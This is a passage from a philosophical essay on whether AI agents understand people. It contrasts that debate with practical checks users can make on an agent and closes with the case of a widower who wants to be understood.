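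A defender of the first view can point out that a psychiatrist who has never been depressed may understand a depressed man better than his wife does, although she lives with him and suffers from his illness too. The usual answer is that the psychiatrist has at least known sadness and fear. That seems right, but it implies that partly similar experience is enough, and nobody has established how similar it must be. The joke experiments also showed that years of friendship don't make people especially good at predicting each other, so sharing a life with someone may not be the best way to know what they will like, though it may still be valuable.

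Most decisions about using an agent don't require settling this dispute, because they depend on facts that Searle and Dennett could agree on. Maya can check whether she endorses the agent's choices a month later, whether it asks her when her instructions don't cover a situation, whether she can read and correct what it has recorded about her, and who pays for its recommendations.

The dispute over whether these systems understand people matters when someone wants to be understood, and not only to get good advice. Suppose a widower talks to an agent about his wife every evening. It remembers her name and asks good questions, and he rates the conversations highly. If he also wants somebody to know what he has lost, it matters to him whether the agent understands him, and his ratings can't show whether it does.
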